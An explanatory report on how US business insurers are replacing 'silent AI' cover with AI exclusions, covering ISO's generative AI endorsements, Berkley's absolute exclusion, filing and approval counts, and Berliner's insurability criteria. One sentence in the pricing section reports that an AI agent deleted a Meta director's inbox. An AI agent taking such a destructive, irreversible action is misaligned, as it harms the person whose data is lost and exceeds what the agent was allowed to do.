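# The exclusion of AI losses from business insurance

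## How business insurance came to cover AI without saying so

Insurers drafted most of the business policies now in force in the United States before the wide use of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio, video or code. Those policies do not mention AI, so they neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude harm caused by AI systems. For several years, insurers and their customers mostly did not address the omission. During 2026, state regulators gave many US insurers permission to add a clause to their standard policies excluding such harm.

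The clause matters most to deployers, the businesses that use an AI system, rather than to the developers that build the underlying models. A hotel chain with a chatbot and a clinic with AI note-taking software are both deployers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited. Others see an ordinary case of a market working out who should pay for a new kind of loss.

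### What a policy promises

An insurance policy is a contract, usually for twelve months, in which a business pays a premium and the insurer takes on a described set of losses up to a limit. The business normally bears the first part of each loss (the deductible, or retention). Joe Lam, a vice president at the data company Verisk who helped write the new AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) that the insurer has to be willing to accept the exposure in exchange for the premium. To set the premium, the insurer estimates how often losses will come and how large they will be. The business usually knows more about its own risk than the insurer can find out, which economists call information asymmetry.

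Liability policies, which pay when somebody else makes a claim against the business, open with a broad promise to cover certain kinds of harm. They then list exclusions, which are losses the insurer will not pay, such as injury the business intended or damage from war. Any harm that fits the promise and is not excluded is covered. To change a standard policy, the insurer attaches an endorsement, an added document that alters its terms. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), one of the new AI endorsements, is a single page with one new exclusion and one definition. An endorsement can also add cover, and if it expressly includes AI-related losses, the customer has affirmative AI cover. Insurers also use sublimits, which cap one type of loss below the policy's overall limit. A firm with a $5 million policy and a $250,000 sublimit for AI losses would receive at most $250,000 toward a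 $3 million AI claim.

Most US general liability policies give the insurer a duty to defend the customer as well as to pay damages. The insurer must hire and pay lawyers when someone sues the business over something the policy might cover, even if the suit turns out to be groundless. Courts generally decide whether the duty applies by comparing the allegations in the complaint with the policy's wording. For a small firm facing a weak claim, the legal defense can be worth more than the policy limit. An exclusion that removes a type of claim from the policy usually also removes the duty to defend against it.

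Insurers buy reinsurance, which pays back part of their own losses and lets a company of moderate size sell policies with limits it could not safely bear alone. Reinsurance works best when losses are scattered. Under accumulation, many policyholders suffer losses from one shared cause, and the claims arrive together. For a few such perils, including terrorism, governments have provided a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a level that private insurers bear. Reinsurers can also exclude AI losses from their contracts, and an insurer whose reinsurer has done so must either keep the whole risk or add the exclusion to the policies it sells.

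### Which policy pays for what

The standard US policy for harm to outsiders is commercial general liability, or CGL. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of wrongs that includes defamation, invasion of privacy and using someone else's copyrighted material in an advertisement. In the traditional wording, neither coverage depends on what tool the business was using. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole defective production run before anyone notices. If the goods then hurt people, the claims fall under Coverage A, just as they would if a tired inspector had passed the goods. CGL insurers generally do not pay for purely financial loss, where a customer loses money but suffers no injury or damage.

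Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, fills that gap. It pays when a mistake in a firm's services costs a client money. Accountants and architects carry it, and software firms buy a version called technology E&O. Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) protects the people who run a company, and often the company itself, against suits over how they ran it, including suits by shareholders who say executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do. Employment practices liability insurance pays for claims of discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, says claims over a biased AI hiring tool fall mainly under this coverage, even if the employer only used a vendor's product.

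Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, network interruptions and similar events. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, says it is a common misconception that a cyber policy also covers AI liability. An AI system can make a flawed decision or write a defamatory paragraph without any intruder or breach. Fenwick, considering different losses, rates cyber policies as currently the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, because many insurers treat AI-driven attacks and deepfake fraud as extensions of perils they already insure.

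Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that most AI lawsuits had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. These are not the areas where the CGL policy is strongest. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by the journal, found that patent infringement made up 11.9 percent of AI cases and copyright infringement 11.2 percent. McMullin expects the first court fights over AI exclusions to involve E&O and D&O policies.

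A grid that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, shows whether eight lines of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 boxes, 13 are marked "available", 9 "limited" and 90 "excluded". Allen interprets the grid as showing that insurers are withdrawing from AI risk, which is probably too strong a reading. The grid dates from October 2025, before insurers could use the standard AI exclusions. Many of the 90 boxes may also reflect the ordinary division of risks between policies, since employment policies, for example, don't cover patent claims even when AI isn't involved. The grid is better evidence that a business with only one or two policies had patchy protection against AI losses before the exclusions spread.

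### How one form reaches thousands of policies

States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States. An insurer licensed by a state, called an "admitted" insurer, generally has to submit new policy wording to that state's insurance department, which is known as a state filing. Some states must approve the wording before the insurer uses it, while others let the insurer start using it but can object later.

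Few insurers want to draft a complete policy and defend it in fifty states, so they start from common text. Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk, writes standard wordings, takes comments from panels of participating insurers and files the results with the states. Insurers may use these ISO forms as written, amend them or not use them. Verisk's *Core Lines 2024 Year In Review* reports a library of more than 30,000 forms and endorsements, and its *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report* counts about 1,998 filings and more than 783 new or revised forms in a single year. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a law firm's estimate that ISO forms underlie roughly 82 percent of US property and casualty policies. The article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, but Lyons also describes ISO as the drafter of the forms that most CGL insurers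 build on.

Insurers asked for a way to handle their new exposure to AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and ISO wrote three endorsements that exclude it, two for the CGL policy and one for a separate policy covering products and finished work. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) records a multistate filing with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026 and describes the endorsements as optional. An endorsement therefore applies to a customer only if the insurer adopts it, the state allows it, and an underwriter attaches it to that customer's policy, normally at the yearly renewal.

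Small firms often hold a businessowners policy instead, which Insurance Services Office's *General ISO Businessowners Overview* (2025) describes as a package of property and liability cover for "Main Street" businesses such as grocers and contractors. Verisk planned to file an optional generative AI exclusion for that policy in the second half of 2026, so many of the smallest customers are likely to see the standard exclusion later than larger ones.

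Surplus-lines insurers are outside most of this system. They sell cover for unusual or hard-to-place risks through specially licensed brokers in states where they hold no ordinary licence, and they generally don't need a regulator to approve their wording. In exchange, their customers usually have no claim on the state guaranty funds that pay out when an admitted insurer fails. Independent Agent reports that some surplus-lines insurers used AI exclusions before most of the market did. The freedom to set their own wording also lets specialists introduce new AI policies quickly, and it means that any count of state filings misses part of the market.

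### Silent AI and the Air Canada chatbot

Coverage lawyers call the older position "silent AI". Regulation Tomorrow uses the term for AI-related risks that policy wordings neither explicitly cover nor exclude, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft defines it in nearly the same way in Reinsurance News. A policy that is silent on AI may therefore or may not cover an AI loss. This position arose without anyone deciding on it, because liability policies mostly describe kinds of harm without specifying the cause. *AI risk and insurance*, a note by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, explains that when an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and caused injury, insurers would probably treat it like any other defective product or operational failure.

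It can be hard to tell which policy would cover an AI loss, even when the facts are simple. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its website chatbot telling a passenger that he could travel after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this. The tribunal treated the answer as a negligent misstatement by the airline. The loss, which CSIS lists among its examples of AI claims, was CAD 812.

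If Air Canada had held the usual US set of policies and sent the bill to its insurers, Coverage A of the CGL policy would not have paid, because the passenger lost only money. Coverage B would not have paid either, because a wrong statement about a fare is not on its list. Most cyber cover would not have applied, since nobody broke into a network or took data, and neither would policies for claims by employees or shareholders. Professional liability comes closest, because it is meant to cover careless statements that cost customers money. But the airline would have needed to hold such a policy and persuade the insurer that answering questions about fares was a professional service. Even then, CAD 812 would have been far below the retention of any large company, so the airline would probably have paid it itself.

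Small changes to the facts move the loss from one policy to another. If the chatbot had falsely told customers that a rival's aircraft were unsafe, the rival's suit would fall under Coverage B. If it had given a customer dangerous advice about a medicine, the claim would look like one for Coverage A. Fenwick calls this "classification risk", meaning that cover depends less on the technology than on how the claimant's lawyers plead the case. ISO's general liability exclusions would have made no difference to the Air Canada loss, because a CGL insurer would not have paid it anyway, but they would matter to an airline facing a claim from the rival or the sick customer.

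Informed people disagree about how far older policies cover AI when they don't mention it. Allen writes that these policies are "generally agreed to cover AI", while McMullin says only that traditional liability policies may cover it, because they do not exclude it. PropertyCasualty360 says that the standard CGL policy never contemplated generative AI, so the endorsements merely clarify what insurers intended, but also that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded the loss before. The second statement is better evidence of what the old wording covered, since an insurer cannot reduce cover that did not exist. The customer's case under that wording looks strong, at least for injury and property damage. For financial losses, it depends on which policies the customer holds and how they define the insured service.

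Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes silent AI as an unquantified and unpriced risk for insurers and a source of uncertainty for customers, who may assume they are covered and learn otherwise when they claim. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), also written for policyholders, says with more confidence that many traditional insurance programmes cover a number of AI risks. In Gallagher's 2026 research, which Regulation Tomorrow cites, one in five insurance professionals said that their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. That figure does not show how many claims insurers paid.

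### From the first forms to the autumn of 2026

The main dates in the move from silence to exclusion are these:

- 2025: ISO writes its three generative AI endorsements and files them with the states. By 6 October PropertyCasualty360 has printed their wording.
- 1 January 2026: the CGL exclusions take effect as an option for insurers.
- 23 April 2026: the technology news outlet behind The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. PYMNTS, summarising the story, adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The percentage is a share of requests, and it does not measure how many policies carry an exclusion.
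- 4 September 2026: CSIS publishes Allen's paper, with its four proposals for government action.
- 18 September 2026: the trade press is still telling brokers that most insurers' wording is silent. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this could leave claims in dispute across cyber, E&O and third-party risks.

An Australian report that insurers were "moving to shut down AI exposures" also circulated in September, but it was dated 27 April, four days after The Information's story. The report, Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026), is based on the note by Lander & Rogers. The firm warned that insurers were starting to close off silent cover as claims grew and the danger of simultaneous losses became clearer, and that companies that did not review their policies might discover the gap only after a claim. It gave no count of exclusions.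 Its note was also milder than the headline, since the firm thought many AI-related losses would probably stay within existing cover in the immediate future unless a policy specifically excluded them, especially where AI was incidental to a traditional business activity.

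## What the new AI exclusions say and how widely they are in use

The three ISO exclusions share an operative phrase and a definition. CG 40 47, the broadest, applies to both halves of the CGL policy and excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 makes the same change only to Coverage B, which covers personal and advertising injury. A retailer with this form would not be covered for a defamatory advertisement written by a chatbot, but would still be covered if a customer got hurt following the chatbot's advice.

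CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office form for the separate policy on finished products and completed jobs, removes cover for AI-related injury and property damage from that policy. Most contractors have their cover for completed jobs inside Coverage A of an ordinary CGL policy instead, so CG 40 47 is the form that would remove it for AI-related losses. Summaries can make CG 35 08 sound wider. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, for example, describes it as targeting the cover a contractor relies on after a job closes.

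### What counts as generative AI

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples of this output, and the list is open-ended. Verisk told Independent Agent that it based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate.

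The exclusion's scope depends heavily on the word "responses". Independent Agent distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content, from regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions. The vision system in Lyons's example is not generative by that definition, because it inspects a part and outputs "pass" or "fail". But a pass mark is arguably a response, and the system did learn from data. If any output of a trained model counts as a response, the exclusion covers credit scoring and fraud filters as well as chatbots. The narrower reading seems closer to what ISO meant, given the form's title and examples, though under that reading the word "responses" adds little.

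The forms set no minimum for how much AI must have contributed to a loss. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, gave the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, Levin said, the exclusion could apply.

The forms also don't specify who has to have used the AI, so a builder that never used a chatbot might fall under the exclusion because its architect used one. In a 2026 webinar, presenters from Insuraviews, a company that turns insurers' regulatory filings into searchable data, said the definitions in the new filings do not separate a firm's own AI tools from AI services it buys from others. They predicted a "broad sweep" when claims arrive, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a summary for members of the independent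 agents' trade association.

ISO filed an assault and battery exclusion at the same time as the AI exclusion, and PropertyCasualty360 prints both. The assault exclusion applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" assault, to failures to prevent it, and to negligence in hiring, training or supervising the person responsible. The AI exclusion has no such wording. A customer could therefore argue that a plaintiff's mere allegation of AI use does not trigger the exclusion, or that careless supervision of staff is a separate cause of the loss. Whether these arguments succeed depends on how courts read "arising out of". The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) in July that there had not yet been a bellwether case on the question.

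### Berkley's wording and the caps in cyber policies

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, introduced an exclusion that leaves much less room for dispute. The trade calls it an "absolute" AI exclusion, and it is written for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies, the last of which protect people who manage employee benefit plans. Independent Agent quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. The exclusion applies no matter who used the AI, and it refers to artificial intelligence in general, so a customer cannot avoid it by showing that a system was not generative.

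Carrier Management reports that the exclusion also applies to a customer's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI, the customer's own AI policies and procedures, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. It would probably apply to a law firm that relied on an expert's report without noticing that AI had invented the citations, even if the firm itself used no AI.

In his paper for CSIS, Allen focuses on the word "alleged". The insurer can invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserts, however weakly, that AI played a part. This matters most for legal costs, because the duty to defend usually depends on what the complaint alleges. A firm could have to pay its own lawyers to prove that it had not used AI.

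Other insurers have chosen wording between these two. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes one policy's exclusion of claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. This exclusion requires a looser link to AI than ISO's does, but it applies only to the insured's own use, so the builder whose architect used AI would keep its cover. The firm advises policyholders that such clauses are negotiable.

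| Wording | Policy it changes | Required link to AI | Type of AI | Whose use counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | CGL, Coverages A and B | "Arising out of" | Generative | Not specified |
| ISO CG 40 48 | CGL, Coverage B only | "Arising out of" | Generative | Not specified |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | "Arising out of" | Generative | Not specified |
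| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O, fiduciary | "Any actual or alleged use" | Any | Anybody's |
| Exclusion quoted by Haynes Boone | Not named | "In any way involving" actual or alleged use | Generative | The insured's |

In cyber insurance, insurers have mostly chosen to cap AI losses rather than exclude them. The Financial Times reported that they were moving to do this, according to PYMNTS. CSIS reports that both cyber and E&O policies contain such caps, called sublimits, set at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. Neither report gives typical amounts or a count of policies, so it is even harder to judge how widespread sublimits are than how widespread exclusions are. A sublimit can also help the customer, because the insurer accepts that it owes something for an AI loss, which a policy that doesn't mention AI leaves open. A small firm with small claims may never reach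 the cap.

Some policies narrow cover for AI losses through wording that does not look like an exclusion. Fenwick warns policyholders to check for it in revised base forms, new definitions, application questions and restrictive carve-backs (exceptions that restore part of the cover an exclusion removes). A search for endorsements with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss most of these changes.

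### AI agents

Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks, such as ordering supplies or changing records, without a person approving each step. Some insurers already name these systems in their exclusions. The Insuraviews presenters found filings that define generative AI to include autonomous agents, large language models and image generators. One presenter said this wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

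ISO's planned commercial filings for 2026 included no separate exclusion for agentic AI. Verisk's list for the year includes optional generative AI exclusions for businessowners and farm policies, but its entry for commercial auto mentions neither generative nor agentic AI. Verisk also runs a "Forms Incubator", where insurers can see drafts that are still in development and others it has no plans to file, so a draft agentic exclusion could exist there well before any regulator received it.

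The existing ISO definition probably applies to most current agents, because an agent built on a language model produces text and code, which are two of the definition's examples. If such an agent ordered the wrong chemical and a worker at a customer's plant was hurt, CG 40 47 would make it much harder to get the claim covered. A separate agentic form would be more useful to an insurer that wanted to exclude agents while still covering ordinary drafting tools, and some customers might prefer that narrower exclusion to CG 40 47.

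The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions in general to split similarly, into blanket exclusions and ones that restore cover for AI use the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit.

### From filing to approval

Nearly all the published figures concern wording that insurers have filed, that states have approved, or that is in force in a state. They do not show whether underwriters have added it to any policies.

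CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurance providers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Berkley, Great American and Fairfax Financial. A filing may only give an insurer the option to exclude AI losses. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that related claims would probably increase. But AIG also said it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

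The Big “I” article calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" and gives several reasons for filing one early. In some states, an insurer may use a form if the regulator has not rejected it within a set time, and that period begins when the insurer files. An insurer may also want the wording ready for a few high-risk accounts, or in case the law changes. Competition discourages wider use. McMullin told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI risk for an extra premium.

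Insuraviews found that seven insurers filed over 60 percent of the generative AI exclusions submitted between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Liberty Mutual and AXA together accounted for almost 28 percent. A presenter took this concentration as a sign of coordinated drafting under ISO's influence. With filings this concentrated, a rise in their number can come from a few large groups, though those groups may have many customers.

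About 40 percent of those exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath. A firm with a $1 million CGL policy and a $10 million umbrella might have the exclusion on the umbrella only. If it lost a $4 million suit over an AI-related injury, the CGL insurer would pay $1 million and the firm would have to find the other $3 million. The presenters expect the exclusions to move down to the primary policies next. (The webinar's much larger totals, such as 5,498 exclusions in umbrella and excess insurance, include exclusions for war, chemicals and everything else.)

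State regulators have seldom blocked the exclusions, although two approval rates from the same week in April differ widely. The Information found that states had approved more than 80 percent of requests, while Insuraviews reported an approval rate of just over 41 percent. But Insuraviews also found that regulators had refused less than 1 percent. More than half of its filings therefore had no decision, presumably because they were pending or because the state did not need to issue one. Of the filings they had decided, regulators had approved more than 97 percent. The Information's figure also concerned subsidiaries of large insurers, whereas Insuraviews collects filings from across the market.

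In the few refusals, according to the presenters, states objected to overly broad language, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, wording that removed the duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws. An absolute exclusion like Berkley's looks more likely than ISO's forms to be refused as overly broad, at least where an insurer has to file it.

### What the count of 2,369 measures

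The most detailed count of exclusions in force comes from Trades Coverage. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369, or 58 percent, were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. Nearly all of the records, 3,955, involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

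Each of the 4,078 records concerns wording that an insurer has submitted in a particular state, not a policy. The number grows quickly because insurers file state by state. If 60 insurers shared the records equally, each would have about 68, roughly what one insurer would produce by filing one form in every state and a second form in some of them. A record in force could apply to any number of customers, including none.

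*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that CG 40 47 became available for insurers to attach in January, names five large insurers that had filed it or an equivalent by April, and cites the 2,369 records. This evidence doesn't show how many policies carry the form. The headline may well be true, though, since one large insurer using the exclusion at renewals could reach thousands of customers in a few weeks.

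Trades Coverage also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells insurance under license and contractors who worry about gaps in their cover are potential customers. That is a reason to be cautious about its warnings of what the exclusions will do, but a weaker reason to doubt its count, which comes from two public filing systems that others can search. If anything, the count understates the whole market, because it leaves out surplus-lines insurers.

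Trades Coverage says that ISO published six standard forms in July 2025, but only three exist for general liability. The other three are most likely versions for umbrella and excess policies, which would fit Insuraviews' finding that many of the filings were for those policies. Verisk's review of 2025 also says that generative AI endorsements were filed in several lines of business that year, and it lists an update to its umbrella endorsements next to the general liability one.

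They are probably not businessowners forms, because Verisk did not plan to file those until the second half of 2026. Where Trades Coverage found exclusions on businessowners policies before then, the insurers had presumably written their own or adapted ISO's text.

### How many policies carry an exclusion

Filing data cannot show how widely the exclusions are in use, since insurers file wordings and not their customers' individual policies. Verisk's Joe Lam told Carrier Management in July that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. McMullin thought the extent of their use might not become clear until renewals started to come in.

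Some policies certainly contain an AI exclusion. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on commercial general liability policies, and Haynes Boone took its example from a policy in use. But two days after the headline about thousands of policies, Rosanes warned that most insurers' wording still did not address AI. Both can be true if only a minority of insurers have started to use the exclusions.

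George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, told Independent Agent in 2025 that 95 percent of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. AIG's position alone suggests that insurers have been slower than that. Lewin-Smith also had a commercial interest in the exclusions, since Testudo was preparing to sell AI liability cover to customers who would lose it.

Insurers normally add an AI exclusion when a policy comes up for its yearly renewal, which limits how fast the exclusions can spread. An insurer that won approval in April 2026 and decided to exclude AI for every customer would not finish until April 2027. An insurer that applied the exclusion only to riskier accounts might never add it to most of its policies. Most US businesses therefore probably still have a CGL policy without an AI exclusion in late 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. Firms that buy high limits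 through several layers of umbrella cover, or whose work visibly relies on AI, are probably more likely to have an exclusion.

### The table with 90 "excluded" boxes

A grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance looks like better evidence that insurers are retreating. The Geneva Association (2025) adapted it from earlier work by the insurance broker Aon. CSIS calls it "the visualization of the retreat" because 90 of its 112 boxes, about 80 percent, are marked "excluded".

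Most boxes in the grid would probably be marked "excluded" even if every AI loss had cover. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one of the eight policies, the grid would have 14 boxes marked "available" and 98, or 88 percent, marked "excluded". A company with all eight policies would still have no gap. The actual grid has 13 available boxes and nine limited ones. It would be more useful to know how many of the 14 risks have no available box under any policy. Allen writes that some AI risks are excluded everywhere, but doesn't say how many.

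Few of the 90 boxes can reflect new AI exclusions, and probably none reflects ISO's, which came into use only after the grid appeared. The grid also shows that cover was still available for losses the new forms were written to exclude. According to Allen, CGL and product liability policies covered bodily injury and property damage from AI defects, cyber policies covered privacy and security breaches, and employment practices policies covered discrimination by AI hiring tools. Theft of financial assets, by contrast, requires a separate crime policy whether or not AI is involved, and most companies do not carry one. Counting exactly how many of the 90 boxes reflect AI exclusions would require knowing the reason behind each one.

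If an insurer attached CG 40 47, the CGL boxes for bodily injury and property damage would change from available to excluded. The customer would lose its main protection against claims for physical harm, but the total would rise only from 90 to the low nineties, because counting boxes gives that loss the same weight as the absence of patent cover from an employment policy.

### The United Kingdom

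Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, from 1 October 2026, reports that some UK insurers are replacing implied, or "silent", AI cover with affirmative wording across major commercial lines, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions. CFC, a London-based specialist insurer, had already added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June, according to CSIS.

The contrast between the US and Britain is real but hard to measure, because UK insurers do not generally need a regulator's approval for commercial policy wording and so Britain has no equivalent of the American filing counts. The British examples are decisions made by a few insurers, while the US figures mostly show what insurers have permission to do. American customers can also buy affirmative cover from specialists, usually as a separate policy.

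Affirmative AI coverage can leave a customer worse off than a policy that doesn't mention AI, because the insurer can define the covered losses narrowly or cap them. A manufacturer whose silent policy would have paid a $3 million injury claim in full could receive only $500,000 under a new clause that expressly covers AI injuries up to that amount.

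## The insurers' case that AI cannot yet be priced

Insurers' main argument for excluding AI is that they don't yet know what to charge for it. That would mean an insurer that leaves AI in a standard policy is guessing at the price, and its other customers eventually pay more if the guess is too low. AIG also told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but insurers routinely cover rising losses and raise their premiums to match.

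### How an insurer calculates a premium

An insurer bases a premium on the expected loss, which is how often claims occur (frequency) multiplied by the average cost of a claim (severity). If 2 in 100 firms make a claim each year and the average claim costs $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000 per firm. The insurer adds its running costs, a profit and a margin for bad years, and might charge $3,000.

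Insurers estimate both numbers from past claims, and a handful of claims is too few for a precise estimate. An insurer that received 200 claims from 10,000 firms could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was between 1.7 and 2.3 percent. One that received 2 claims from 100 firms would also estimate 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7 percent. At $100,000 per claim, the expected loss per firm could be anywhere from $240 to $7,000.

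Severity is even harder to estimate, because rare large claims dominate the average. Ninety-nine claims of $10,000 and one of $10 million average about $110,000. An insurer whose records did not yet include the large claim would put the average at $10,000 and charge about an eleventh of what it needed to cover claims.

With most new risks, insurers offer low limits at first and raise them as claims data accumulate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this will not work for AI agents. The report was led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures such agents. It cites estimates that the length of task an agent can finish without human help doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a twelve-month policy. One year's claims would then come from systems that customers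 had already replaced. The argument seems right for firms that keep giving agents bigger jobs, but it is weaker for a firm that uses AI for the same narrow task every year, because a newer model may just make fewer mistakes.

Insurers may also learn less than usual from individual claims. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward, because agents leave limited records and can behave differently when given the same task twice. If an insurer cannot establish what caused a loss, it cannot tell which other customers face the same risk.

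### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association report that also contains the 112-box grid, applies them to generative AI. It marks minimal challenges in green, some challenges in yellow, and a "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models" in red.

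| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | The difficulty with generative AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance at a predictable rate | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | Probably yellow |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | Faulty code, or failures in healthcare and finance, could do damage on a very large scale | Red |
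| Average loss amount | A moderate typical loss | Misinformation and regulatory fines could be expensive | Red |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate and spread the risk | Data are scarce now, but losses should be frequent enough in the medium term | Probably green |
| Information asymmetry | An insurer that knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how firms manage them | Red |
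| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes up prices, especially for small firms | Yellow |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits | Yellow |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | Yellow |
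| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | Yellow |

Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS gives two lists of the three red criteria. Its opening judgments list maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but its later discussion replaces loss frequency with average loss amount. The later list is correct, since it matches the three problems that Jia and colleagues single out in their research summary.

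Because of this slip, the opening list probably presents as an outright failure the criterion that generative AI comes closest to meeting, loss frequency. CSIS counts three reds, five yellows and one green. Its description of the yellows includes both market criteria and both societal ones, so randomness and loss frequency must be the fifth yellow and the green. Loss frequency is more likely to be the green, because Jia and colleagues expect it to be sufficient in the medium term but call the randomness criterion challenging. The error matters because time alone will supply data on frequency, but more data will not reduce the largest possible loss.

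CSIS also treats the ratings as a test that AI has failed, which is more than the researchers claim. Jia and colleagues call the evaluation inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. Their survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers mainly measured demand, and the ratings rest on the researchers' own reasoning. The red rating for average loss is particularly open to question. Writing for actuaries in *Insights*, Eling, Jia and Wang say they expect the average loss to be significant but that historical data to model such losses are scarce. The rating is therefore a forecast, and it is hard to check because of the same lack of data that troubles insurers.

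Jia and colleagues think, however, that traditional AI, which sorts or predicts from existing data, meets the criteria relatively well. Michael Berger of the reinsurer Munich Re, which insures the performance of AI systems, described a loss on one of these systems in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger*. A client's model did not adapt quickly enough to a change, and for a couple of months its automated decisions were wrong more often than expected. Berger said the losses Munich Re had seen came from statistical randomness or changes in the underlying data, never from a mistake by the data science team. Insurers can measure such error rates. This supports exclusions limited to generative AI, like ISO's, better than exclusions that apply to any AI, like Berkley's.

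Even within generative AI, some harms are harder to insure than others. The consultancy Privcore sorted them into four classes by the number of claims, their size and how closely they are correlated. It thought insurers were highly likely to be able to cover the first two classes, but that cover for the third might be less affordable. It thought only the fourth class, with many large and highly correlated claims, might fail Berliner's criteria.

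### What the insurer cannot see

CSIS regards information asymmetry as the most fundamental of the three failures. It can lead to adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy.

Suppose that half of an insurer's potential customers are careful with AI and expect losses of $10,000 a year, while the other half are careless and expect $50,000. The careful firms would pay up to $20,000 for cover, because they value protection against a bad year. If the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, it must charge everyone at least the average expected loss of $30,000, plus expenses. The careful firms refuse to pay that much, so the insurer covers only the careless ones and loses $20,000 on each until it raises the price to $50,000. The careful firms go without insurance, even though they would have paid more than their expected losses.

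The result depends on the mix of customers. If at least three-quarters of the firms were careful, the average loss would be $20,000 or less and all of them could stay insured. An insurer that doesn't know the mix cannot tell whether its price is sustainable. A reliable check on each firm would also solve the problem, as long as it cost less than the $10,000 gap between what a careful firm expects to lose and what it would pay.

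This example fits separate AI policies better than CGL. Most businesses buy a CGL policy for reasons unrelated to AI, so a careful firm would be unlikely to cancel it because a small part of the premium covered losses from other firms' chatbots. But exclusions can create adverse selection where it did not exist. Once some insurers exclude AI, firms with risky systems have a reason to move to insurers that still cover it, and those insurers then have a reason to exclude it too.

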